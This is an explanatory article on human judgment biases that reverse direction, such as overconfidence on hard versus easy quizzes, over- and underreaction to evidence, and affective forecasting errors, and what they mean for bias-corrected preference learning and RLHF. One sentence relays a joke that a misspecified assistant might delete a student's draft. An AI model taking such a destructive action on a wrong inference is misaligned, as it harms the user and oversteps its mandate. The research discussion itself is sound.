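# Human judgment biases that reverse direction, and what they do to bias-corrected preference learning

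## How machines learn preferences from people, and what it means to correct for a bias

Preference learning is a type of machine learning in which a computer system learns what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. In chess, a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but no comparable score exists for a helpful reply or a well-cleaned table. Developers use human judgments in place of the missing score, and those judgments contain systematic errors. Some researchers try to correct for the errors, which requires knowing their direction. That direction can, however, vary with the task, as people tend to overestimate how well they have done on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

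### From human judgments to a reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long it takes to repaint a bedroom, and its language model drafts two answers. Answer A is one afternoon. Answer B is a day or two, because the first coat has to dry. A paid rater reads both and marks the one they think is better. That judgment is a preference comparison. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique central to the success of ChatGPT, uses large collections of these comparisons to train models.

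Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather comparisons and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small added component that outputs one number for the quality of an answer. Finally, the first model writes many new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

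The rater has only picked a winner, so developers need a rule that connects picks to scores. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of preferring one option rise exponentially with its lead in reward. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, it reads:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow reward. If A leads by one point, the rater has a 73% chance of picking A when β = 1 and a 95% chance when β = 3. When β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either option, whatever the lead. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. For each comparison, the program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the option the rater chose. With β = 1 and a one-point lead for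 A, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising pick moves the scores further than an expected one.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes nothing. A rater who is equally generous to all answers therefore does no harm, but one who is generous toward a particular kind of answer does. If raters treat a confident tone as worth half a point more than it really is, the reward model learns to count that half point as quality, and the chatbot drifts toward sounding confident. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions this case, in which a rater rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

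Using a single β for all comparisons does not protect against this. Doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a wrong β only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the matching result for systems that learn by watching a demonstrator. Misjudging how random the demonstrator is only rescales the reward, but if the demonstrator is mistaken about the objective, no number of further demonstrations removes the error.

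Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what a demonstrator values from how they act. The aim is to find a reward under which the observed behaviour would make sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to Ng and Russell's work of 2000. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Researchers usually assume that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to many options. Data alone cannot settle which reward is correct, because several different rewards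 can explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who always takes the longer road may love the view or may be wrong about the distance.

### Bias as an error with a direction

A bias is a systematic error in judgment relative to a stated standard. It has a size and a direction, measured as the average judgment minus the value given by the standard. If a group gets 70% of its answers right, its bias is +10 points when it reports being 80% sure of them and −10 points when it reports being 60% sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry uses shots at a target to distinguish bias from random scatter, where scatter spreads the shots and bias moves their centre. Averaging over more raters reduces the scatter but not the bias.

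Accuracy is the obvious standard for judgments of fact. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond used "correspondence" for the fit between a judgment and a fact, and "coherence" for the fit among a person's own judgments. Some researchers hold that preferences can be judged only by coherence, since a liking for apples is neither true nor false. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, allows that a preference can also be judged by how well it serves some further end, such as evolutionary fitness, but someone then has to choose that end.

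Consistency is a weaker standard for correcting bias than it looks. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1990 experiment in which one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. A second group received the mug first and then decided whether to sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The gap is hard to justify, but the data do not show which figure is the mistake. The sellers have a bias of +$4.00 if the choosers' price is the standard, and the choosers have a bias of −$4.00 if the sellers' price is, so the direction of the error depends on which standard is chosen.

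Infante and colleagues accept that when energy suppliers sell an identical product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has clearly made a mistake. They see no similar standard for judging a choice between an apple and a Mars bar. In another experiment, workers chose differently between these snacks depending on the time of day, even though the snack would arrive a week later.

Researchers can ask people how long they expect a disappointment to last, then ask how they feel when that time has passed. These later reports are an imperfect standard for true preferences, because reports of happiness also depend on context. People give more weight to whichever part of life currently holds their attention, so Infante and colleagues doubt that defining true preferences in terms of happiness solves the problem.

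That leaves people's own considered judgment. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Where a rule and a choice conflicted, participants could reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, which suggests they saw the original choices as mistakes.

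Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the earlier design had exaggerated people's support for the rules. They dropped the implausible decoy rules shown beside the standard ones and let participants revisit all their choices, not just those that raised a conflict. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, roughly 70% were now intentional and 30% were mistakes. Regret is one motive for breaking a rule on purpose. In one of their problems, the first lottery offers a slightly better overall chance of winning something, but there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that outcome has a reason to choose the second.

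*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports a replication with 451 participants and a reanalysis of the original data, with mixed results. People wanted to follow the rules, but they treated violations as mistakes for only some of them. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. There was no evidence that people saw violations of four other rules as errors. Considered judgment is probably the most defensible standard for preferences, but it gives an answer only for some errors, and that answer depends on how the experimenter sets up the reconsideration.

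### Shrinking biases, sign reversals and preference reversals

Suppose raters overestimate the quality of confident answers by 20 points on medical questions and by 5 points on cooking questions. The bias is smaller for cooking but has the same direction. If the raters instead underestimated confident cooking answers by 5 points, this would be a sign reversal, a change in the bias's direction between tasks, questions or people. Either case could be summarized as the bias "disappearing" in cooking, but the two have different consequences for anyone who wants to correct it.

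A preference reversal, despite the similar name, is a switch from one option to another when the description or the moment of choice changes but the options don't. The mug experiment implies one, since at an offer of $5 the typical seller keeps the mug and the typical chooser takes the money. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that involves time. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later, some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow.

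Choices can flip in this way even when the bias behind them always has the same direction. Ownership could flip the choice at $5, for example, while always raising the price people put on a thing. The bias would reverse sign only if owners in some setting valued things less than choosers did. A bias can also change sign without changing any choice, if one option's lead in value is larger than the error. So evidence that framing changes choices does not by itself show that any bias reverses.

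### Ways to correct for a bias

The simplest correction is to subtract an estimated offset. If raters overstate their confidence by 10 points on average, the correction subtracts 10 points. Reward models, for example, tend to score longer answers higher, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a length penalty during training as one remedy. A correction is fixed when its direction and size are set in advance and apply everywhere, such as the same deduction per word for every question. It is conditional when the deduction depends on the case, so that a long answer loses points if the user asked for a phone number but not if they asked for an essay. For comparisons, the correction has to change the difference between the two answers' scores, because subtracting the same amount from both cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula.

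A more ambitious approach builds an explicit model of the biased person and infers which reward would lead that person to act as observed. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A system that assumes noisy but unbiased choice cannot distinguish between a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier and one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. People usually underestimate how long tasks take, and a system that includes this bias can infer that the student wanted to make the deadline, but the inference depends on the direction of the assumed error.

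It also depends on choosing the right error. If the system instead explains the student's behaviour as too strong a preference for immediate reward, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues joke that such an assistant might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. This kind of mismatch between the assumed model of a person and how the person really judges or acts is called misspecification.

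An explicit model is a fixed correction when it applies one account of human error to every person and task. It becomes conditional when the account varies with the task or the system estimates it afresh from data. Shah and colleagues' system learns how a demonstrator plans, assuming that the person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption because people "likely have different biases for different tasks". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for modelling people's imperfect behaviour assume that the behaviour stays the same over time, which is false of anyone who is still learning.

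One can also leave the direction of each judgment alone and give suspect judgments less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by replacing the single β with a separate value for every comparison. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The weight is then

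β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for illustration, a pick with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully. A pick with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly counts at all. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a related idea to demonstrations, with a separate β for each feature of a task, so that a person's movements can be strong evidence about one feature and weak evidence about another.

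Down-weighting is more cautious than subtraction in that it never turns a vote for A into a vote for B. It can still fail by discarding sound judgments and keeping unsound ones. The language model that Horter and colleagues used as a detector recognised some biases better than others. On the larger of their two datasets, they checked it against 20 labelled examples per bias and inverted its scores where they pointed the wrong way. The weight therefore depends on the individual comparison, but the direction of the detector's scores is fixed for each type of bias. The method also assumes that people have true preferences that their biased choices obscure. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but defend the approach by saying that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less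 rational. Infante and colleagues would object that an inconsistent choice does not show that a consistent preference lies underneath it.

Conditional corrections need more data than fixed ones. A developer who estimates one offset from a thousand judgments gets a fairly stable figure. Splitting the same judgments among fifty kinds of question leaves twenty for each, so the fifty estimates will be noisier. This is a version of the bias-variance trade-off, and it is a sound reason to prefer a fixed correction as long as the error points the same way for every kind of question.

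Developers must learn the direction of a bias from a source such as a pilot study, the psychological literature or a few labelled examples, and they then apply the correction in settings where nobody has measured the bias. If the bias runs the other way in those settings, the correction increases the error. Suppose raters are 10 points overconfident on hard questions and 10 points underconfident on easy ones. A developer who measures only the hard questions and deducts 10 points everywhere will double the error on the easy ones. How often this happens depends first on whether human biases really change sign or only seem to because of how psychologists measure them.

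## Experiments on confidence in hard and easy tasks

Psychologists have reported overconfidence in hundreds of studies, but the word covers several errors, and only some of them change direction. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who got three quiz answers right believes she got five. Overplacement is overrating yourself relative to others, as when a student believes she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When people give a range they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time.

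Most researchers have measured overestimation one question at a time. Participants decide, for example, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then state how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%. Someone who is too sure of that answer is both overestimating their performance and overprecise, so this method cannot separate the two errors. Moore and Healy instead asked participants about their score on a whole quiz. A participant can then be too sure that they did badly, which combines overprecision with underestimation.

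### Where the direction changes

In the older research that Moore and Healy reviewed, easy tasks tend to produce underestimation and overplacement, while hard tasks produce overestimation and underplacement. People routinely rate themselves below the median at juggling and unicycling. In one study, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average, when the average should have been about 50%. New drivers think they are worse than average, and experienced drivers think they are better.

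Similar reversals occur outside tests of skill. People overestimate their control over events when they have little of it and underestimate it when they have a lot. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet believe their risk is lower than that of other smokers. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, which is called the planning fallacy, but they can overestimate it when the task is short. A system like the one that inferred a student's wish to meet a deadline would then correct in the wrong direction.

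Moore and Healy measured all three kinds of overconfidence on the same task by giving 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. The participants took an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before every quiz, they estimated the probability of each of the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after answering the questions but before seeing the correct answers. They earned money for both good scores and accurate predictions.

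Before the quizzes, participants expected, on average, to score 5.36 and the other person to score the same. The table gives the errors in their estimates after they answered the questions. The overplacement figures adjust for any real difference between the two people's scores.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
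| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64. A single deduction for "overconfidence" would therefore be hard to get right even within one quiz, because on a hard quiz people overestimate their score and underestimate their rank. Participants' errors did not decline steadily with practice, even though they saw their own score and the other person's after each round.

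### How compression produces both errors

Moore and Healy's explanation relies on compression, the tendency of judgments to shift toward a middle value. People therefore overestimate low quantities and underestimate high ones. Here the middle value is the score a person expected before the quiz.

In their model, a person's score is the sum of two parts. One is the ease of the quiz, which is the same for everyone and has mean m and variance vS. The other is a personal component, which reflects skill or luck and has mean zero and variance vL. After the quiz, the person has a gut feeling about how it went, modeled as a signal y equal to the true score plus a random error with variance vE.

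The best estimate of any score is a weighted average of the prior expectation m and the signal y. The signal's total variance is vS + vL + vE. Of this, vS + vL comes from the person's own score, but only vS comes from something they share with other people. The remaining share is the weight that belongs on the prior expectation:

Weight on m for one's own score = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

Weight on m for another person's score = (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE)

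The second weight is larger whenever vL is above zero, so estimates of other people are more compressed.

Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz. With vS = 5, vL = 3 and vE = 2, she puts a weight of 0.2 on that expectation when judging herself and 0.5 when judging someone else. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, her signal will be 9 on average. She estimates 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 for herself and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7 for the other person, so she underestimates her own score by 0.8 and believes she won by 1.2 points when they tied. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, she estimates 1.8 for herself and 3 for the other person, so she overestimates her own score by 0.8 and believes she lost by 1.2 points.

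The student is reasoning correctly when she discounts a strong feeling of success, since it may come partly from a high score and partly from an error in the feeling. Across all the occasions when she estimates 8.2, her true scores average 8.2. She looks biased only to a researcher who knows her true scores and selects the occasions when she scored 9.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) described a similar puzzle for probability judgments. Researchers generally find people underconfident when they sort judgments by the objective probability, but tend to find them overconfident when they sort by the stated probability and then check how often people were right. Random error around accurate judgments can produce both results.

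A developer who knows that the quiz was unusually easy, when the student did not, can improve on her estimate of 8.2 by raising it. If the developer sees only her estimate, 8.2 is already the best available figure, and moving it further from the middle to undo the compression would make it worse.

The model's predictions require only that a person's estimate fall somewhere between their expectation and the evidence. Participants are not perfect reasoners, nor do Moore and Healy claim they are, but the estimates largely met this condition. When Moore and Healy fitted a regression to the estimates people made after each quiz, a participant's actual score had a coefficient of 0.86 for the estimate of their own score and 0.31 for the estimate of the other person's. The coefficients on their earlier expectations were 0.08 and 0.28, respectively. People who were less certain of their score also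 underestimated more on easy quizzes and overestimated more on hard ones.

In the simple model, errors change direction at the expected score, which was 5.36, but the lines fitted to the data crossed at about 7. Moore and Healy suggest that this is because people have better information about their performance on easy questions. Most people know whether they have named the capital of the United States correctly, but not whether they have named the best-selling album correctly. A correction that assumed errors change direction at the expected score would have the wrong sign for some quizzes.

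### Why overprecision persists

Overprecision did not reverse in the quiz experiment. Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which each participant assigned a total probability closest to 90%. The average total was 90.5%, but the ranges contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. The gap appeared at every level of difficulty. It was widest before the quiz, when the ranges contained 55.1% of the true scores, and narrower after it, when they contained 85.6%. In other studies, changing the form of the question has made overprecision larger or smaller without turning it into underprecision.

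The compression model does not explain overprecision, as Moore and Healy acknowledge. Compression shifts the centre of a belief, in opposite directions on either side of a middle value, whereas overprecision concerns the belief's width. One plausible cause is that people overlook ways they could be wrong. Each oversight narrows the belief, whether the task is hard or easy, so there is no obvious point at which the error would change direction.

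Overprecision can also hide compression. If the student in the example wrongly took her gut feeling to be exact, she would ignore her expectation when estimating her score. Her estimates would then average 9 on the easy quiz and 1 on the hard one, with no bias in either. But they would include all the noise in her gut feeling, so her average squared error across quizzes would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. Removing a measured bias can therefore make estimates less accurate, even when the correction is in the right direction.

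### The case that the hard–easy effect is an artefact

The hard–easy effect is the change from overconfidence on hard questions to underconfidence on easy ones. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that the change happened when people got about 75% of two-choice questions right. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that most of the effect comes from the way psychologists measure it.

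One problem is that the confidence scale has limits. On a two-choice question, it runs from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty, so someone who is certain can err only downward when choosing a number, and someone who is guessing can err only upward. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of these errors from almost 40,000 answers. The errors alone would produce 6 percentage points of overconfidence on questions people get right half the time and 6 points of underconfidence on questions they always get right.

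Another problem is linear dependency. Researchers calculate overconfidence as stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers, then plot the result against that same proportion. Two people might each get 75% right in the long run and report 75% confidence. If one draws a lucky set of questions and gets 80% while the other gets 70%, the first looks 5 points underconfident on an "easy" test and the second looks 5 points overconfident on a "hard" one, although neither is biased. One remedy, which Klayman and colleagues had found in 1999, is to use half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

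Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 sets of data from their own laboratory. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the proportion correct. Correcting only for the scale ends reduced this to 4.1 points, and correcting only for linear dependency reduced it to 4.2. Applying both corrections reduced it to 2.0 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The remaining effect ran from about 3 points of overconfidence at 50% correct to 6 points of underconfidence at 100%.

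This is good evidence that the usual figures are too large, but weaker evidence that the effect is absent. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one correction is applied on top of another. Their 95% interval for the final figure runs from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 0.7, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one about three-quarters the size of the original.

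They also object to how the questions are chosen. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so they may include too many questions on which a sensible guess fails. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of selected questions with 35 representative samples, in which researchers drew items at random from a defined set, such as all countries. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the representative ones, so overconfidence was 9 points in the first group and 1 point in the second.

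Griffin and Tversky had objected to earlier comparisons because representative questions are easier. Juslin and colleagues responded by comparing hard samples of both kinds, matched for accuracy at about 65%. Overconfidence was still 10 points for the selected questions and 5 points for the representative ones. Difficulty therefore does not explain the whole gap, although the matched comparison included only 12 representative samples.

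Harvey (1997) objected to the argument from random error for a different reason. He thought that those who call overconfidence an artefact use the word "overconfidence" for something quite unlike what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The source of the apparent bias also matters for correcting it. Slips at the ends of a scale are present in the recorded ratings, so a system trained on those ratings inherits them, whatever their psychological cause. Linear dependency exists only in the researcher's calculation, so a developer who corrected for the bias it creates would alter sound judgments. If a developer used trick questions to estimate how much to subtract from people's confidence, the estimate would be too large for ordinary questions.

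Moore and Healy's quiz experiment avoids part of this critique. They set the difficulty of the quizzes in advance and averaged over many participants, so a few people's luck cannot account for the difference between easy and hard quizzes. The ends of the scale are still a problem, because with an average score of 0.71 on the hard quizzes, participants had far more room to guess too high than too low. This floor may have raised their estimates of other people's scores even more than estimates of their own, since they were less certain about other people's scores. The reported numbers do err in opposite directions on easy and hard quizzes, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much of this reversal comes from expectations and how much from the floor.

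### Overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence

Compression also affects how far people change their minds. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) starts from the observation that people often know which way a piece of news points but not how much it should count. For example, they may know that a good poll raises a candidate's chances, but not by how much. Someone who is unsure will treat the news as if its strength were closer to some intermediate level, and so will react too much to weak news and too little to strong news.

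In the main experiment, 500 people recruited online saw only the suit of a card drawn from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. They then stated the probability that the card came from each deck. A spade is weak evidence if spades make up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, and strong evidence if the shares are 90% and 10%.

The strength S of a card is the natural logarithm of the odds it gives in favour of the likelier deck. On average, participants behaved as if the strength were

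perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

For the 55% card, S is 0.20 and the formula gives 0.26, or an answer of about 56.5%. For the 90% card, S is 2.20 and the formula gives 1.60, or about 83%. The crossover is at 64%. Participants treated very weak cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong cards as about two-thirds as strong.

The ends of the probability scale probably did not cause the overreaction, because the correct answers for weak cards are near 50%. People who know which way to move might treat 50% as a floor. But when a card carried no information, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%, so they were not moving away from it just because they had been shown a card.

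Earlier researchers had missed the overreaction because they hadn't tested weak enough evidence. Benjamin concluded in a 2019 survey of such experiments that underreaction was "by far the dominant direction of bias". But in all the comparable studies the survey covered, the card or its equivalent pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. A developer who relied on that literature would have had good reason to apply a fixed correction that strengthens people's reactions, which would have been the wrong direction for weak evidence.

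Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern among 500 basketball fans, who estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. The study judged these estimates against a calculator based on past games. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times as much weight as the calculator did, and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds as much. They switched from overweighting events to underweighting them around the third quarter.

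Nobody knows the correct probability in real markets, so the researchers needed a test that doesn't require it. If people update correctly, the movement in their beliefs should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). Suppose a team's chance rises from 50% to 53% and then returns to 50%. The movement is 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018, but uncertainty has not fallen. This can happen by chance in one match, but the two quantities should balance over thousands of matches.

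Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to more than 5 million betting transactions on about 260,000 sporting events. The betting odds moved too much early in a match, when most news is weak, and generally too little later, when news is stronger. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much until roughly ten trading days before the options expired, after which the pattern reversed. The card experiment is a cleaner test of the explanation, because market prices combine many traders' beliefs with their attitudes to risk, and other errors can also cause excess movement. But since the reversal also appears in real markets, it is harder to dismiss as a product of low stakes or an artificial task.

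The strength of the evidence does not fully predict the direction of the error. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) found that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction in complex environments, where limited attention leads people to simplify the problem. According to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, neglecting one feature of the evidence produces the familiar pattern, but neglecting several can disrupt it. A correction based on strength alone would probably do better than a fixed one on tasks like the card experiment, but it could still fail when the question changes.

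### Whether overconfidence is a stable trait

A developer could instead correct each rater separately by testing them once, estimating how overconfident they are, and deducting that amount from all their later judgments. This would work only if a person's overconfidence carried over from one task to another.

The evidence that some people are consistently more overconfident than others is mixed. Klayman and colleagues found correlations of around 0.5 between people's overestimation on different tests of knowledge. West and Stanovich found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.24 between overconfidence on a general knowledge test and overconfidence in a game of sliding pennies into a target zone. Men have overplaced themselves more than women in some studies of arithmetic and investing, but other studies of financial tasks have found no difference. Moore and Healy measured personality, gender, narcissism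 and cognitive ability, among other things, and found that none of these correlated significantly with any of the three kinds of overconfidence.

Testing each rater once also brings back linear dependency. A rater who draws an unlucky set of questions will look overconfident and receive too large a deduction. Using separate questions to measure ability and overconfidence would help but would require a longer test.

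Even if confidence were a perfectly stable trait, correcting for it would not remove a bias that reverses direction. Correlations show whether the same people are more confident than others on each task, which can be true even when everyone's bias changes direction. The raters imagined earlier have an average bias of +10 points on hard questions and −10 on easy ones. If one of them is always 4 points more confident than the average, her bias is +14 on hard questions and −6 on easy ones. Subtracting her personal 4 points leaves +10 and −10, the same problem the developer started with.

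Overprecision is the best candidate for a personal correction because it rarely changes direction. In the quiz experiment, the measure of participants' certainty had a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.21 for overestimation and 0.29 for overplacement. A reliability of 1 would mean perfectly consistent differences between people. But the 0.95 comes from one kind of question, repeated in a session of about 90 minutes, so it does not show that someone who is too sure of a quiz score will also be too sure which of two chatbot answers is better.

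## Experiments on how long people expect feelings to last

Many preferences depend on a guess about future feelings. Someone may turn down a job abroad because they expect to be lonely for a year, or stay in a relationship because they expect a breakup to hurt for months. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. A system that learns from people's choices cannot easily separate what they value from their forecasting errors. The best-known forecasting error is the durability bias, the tendency to overestimate how long an emotional reaction will last.

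### Breakups, tenure and elections

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies that looked for the bias. In the first, psychology students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup expected to score 3.89 two months after one. Students who had gone through one in the past two months scored 5.42, about the same as the 5.27 of those who never had. Forecasts about a happy event, starting a relationship, were accurate. Single students expected to score 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for up to six months scored 5.91.

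The students who predicted how they would feel after a breakup were not the same students who had been through one, and some of those who had been through one had presumably wanted it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied assistant professors, who almost never want to be refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected their happiness to average 3.42 over the five years after a refusal, but people who had been refused reported an average of 4.71, though there were only seven of them. Forecasts for the sixth to tenth years were close to the happiness people reported.

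A third study followed the same people over time. Texans who had just voted in the 1994 election for governor predicted how happy they would be in a month. A month later, the researchers reached 25 of them by telephone. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but it was 5.33. Their opinion of the winner, George Bush, had also improved, which they had not predicted. Across the three studies, the bias was much stronger for bad events than for good ones.

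All three studies compared predicted and reported happiness at a given date, not predicted and actual recovery times. Someone whose forecast for two months after a breakup is too gloomy may have overestimated either how far their happiness would fall or how long it would take to recover. Psychologists later adopted the term "impact bias" for overestimating either the strength or the duration of a reaction.

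### Neglected coping and narrow focus

Gilbert and colleagues proposed that people fail to anticipate how well they will cope with a setback. People find excuses, question the competence of whoever criticized them, or decide that they never wanted what they failed to get. The researchers call these habits the "psychological immune system" and use "immune neglect" for the failure to allow for them.

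One experiment tested the idea by staging a job interview. Women at the University of Texas answered questions into a microphone for a chance to earn $25, and all of them received a rejection letter. Half believed that one business student had made the decision alone, using questions with little relevance to the job. The rest believed that three students had judged them independently on relevant questions and all found them unfit. The first rejection was less fair and so easier to dismiss. On a ten-point scale, participants expected their happiness ten minutes later to be 1.90 points below its starting level after the unfair rejection and 2.00 points below it after the fair one. It actually fell by 1.26 points after the fair rejection and did not fall after the unfair one. Participants had not foreseen that an unfair rejection would be easier to get over.

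Coping may not explain the whole gap, because the women overestimated the immediate drop as well as how long it would last. They had expected an immediate drop of about 2.1 points in both conditions, but the drops they reported on reading the letter were only 0.40 and 0.68.

Immune neglect also cannot explain errors about good events, such as Democrats' overestimates of how happy Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996 would make them. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) proposed a second cause, also called focalism, which is that people imagine an event in isolation and forget that work, meals and friends will soon take up their attention too. In the paper's first study, 88 college football fans predicted how they would feel after a coming match. About half of them first estimated how many hours they would spend on ten everyday activities on a day soon after the match, then planned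 that day hour by hour. These fans made more moderate predictions for the three days after the match, for both a win and a loss. They also expected to think about the match less, which statistically explained part of the difference. The exercise did not change their predictions of how they would feel immediately after the match.

The two causes call for different corrections. If immune neglect causes the error, a system should discount only forecasts about bad events, and most heavily when the event is easy to explain away. If the cause is focalism, it should discount forecasts about good events too, but not forecasts of how people will feel in the first hours. Gilbert and colleagues list other causes, including exaggeration that serves a purpose. A student who tells herself that failing algebra would ruin her life may be trying to make herself study, and correcting her forecast could remove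 her reason to study.

### Errors in the other direction

In *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad*, Gilbert, Lieberman and colleagues (2004) asked people how long they would dislike someone who had hurt them. Participants expected to dislike a person who hurt them a lot for longer than one who hurt them a little, but the opposite happened. The proposed explanation is that only intense distress triggers coping, so it may end sooner than mild distress. Psychologists call this the region-beta paradox. In the same way, someone who walks to shops a mile away but cycles to anything further may reach the more distant shop first.

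People can rank the durations of two feelings in the wrong order even when their bias doesn't change sign. Suppose a person expects a small insult to upset them for four days and a large one for ten, but the small insult actually upsets them for three days and the large one for two. Both forecasts are too long, so the bias has one direction, yet the ranking is backwards. Reducing both forecasts by the same percentage can't correct the ranking. Halving them, for example, gives two days and five, which leaves the order backwards and makes the forecast for the small insult too short.

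People sometimes underestimate their future feelings, which reverses the sign of the bias. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) reviews several cases. People underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger when they have to make a good impression. They also underestimate their reactions to experiences with vivid physical cues, such as the smell of baking cookies, that they did not have in mind when they made the forecast. The proposed cause resembles focalism in that forecasters leave out details of the future, but here the missing details strengthen the feeling instead of weakening it.

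Lench and colleagues also describe 2017 work by Buechel and colleagues, which found that people tend to overestimate their reactions to events that provoke strong feelings, such as important or long ones, and underestimate their reactions to minor or short ones. These forecasts are too spread out, whereas estimates of quiz scores are compressed, so a developer who stretched the forecasts to undo compression would make them worse.

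### The dispute over a general question

Some of the apparent overestimation may come from a mismatch between questions. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. After the event, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about their feelings toward the event, and so predict those feelings but later report their general happiness.

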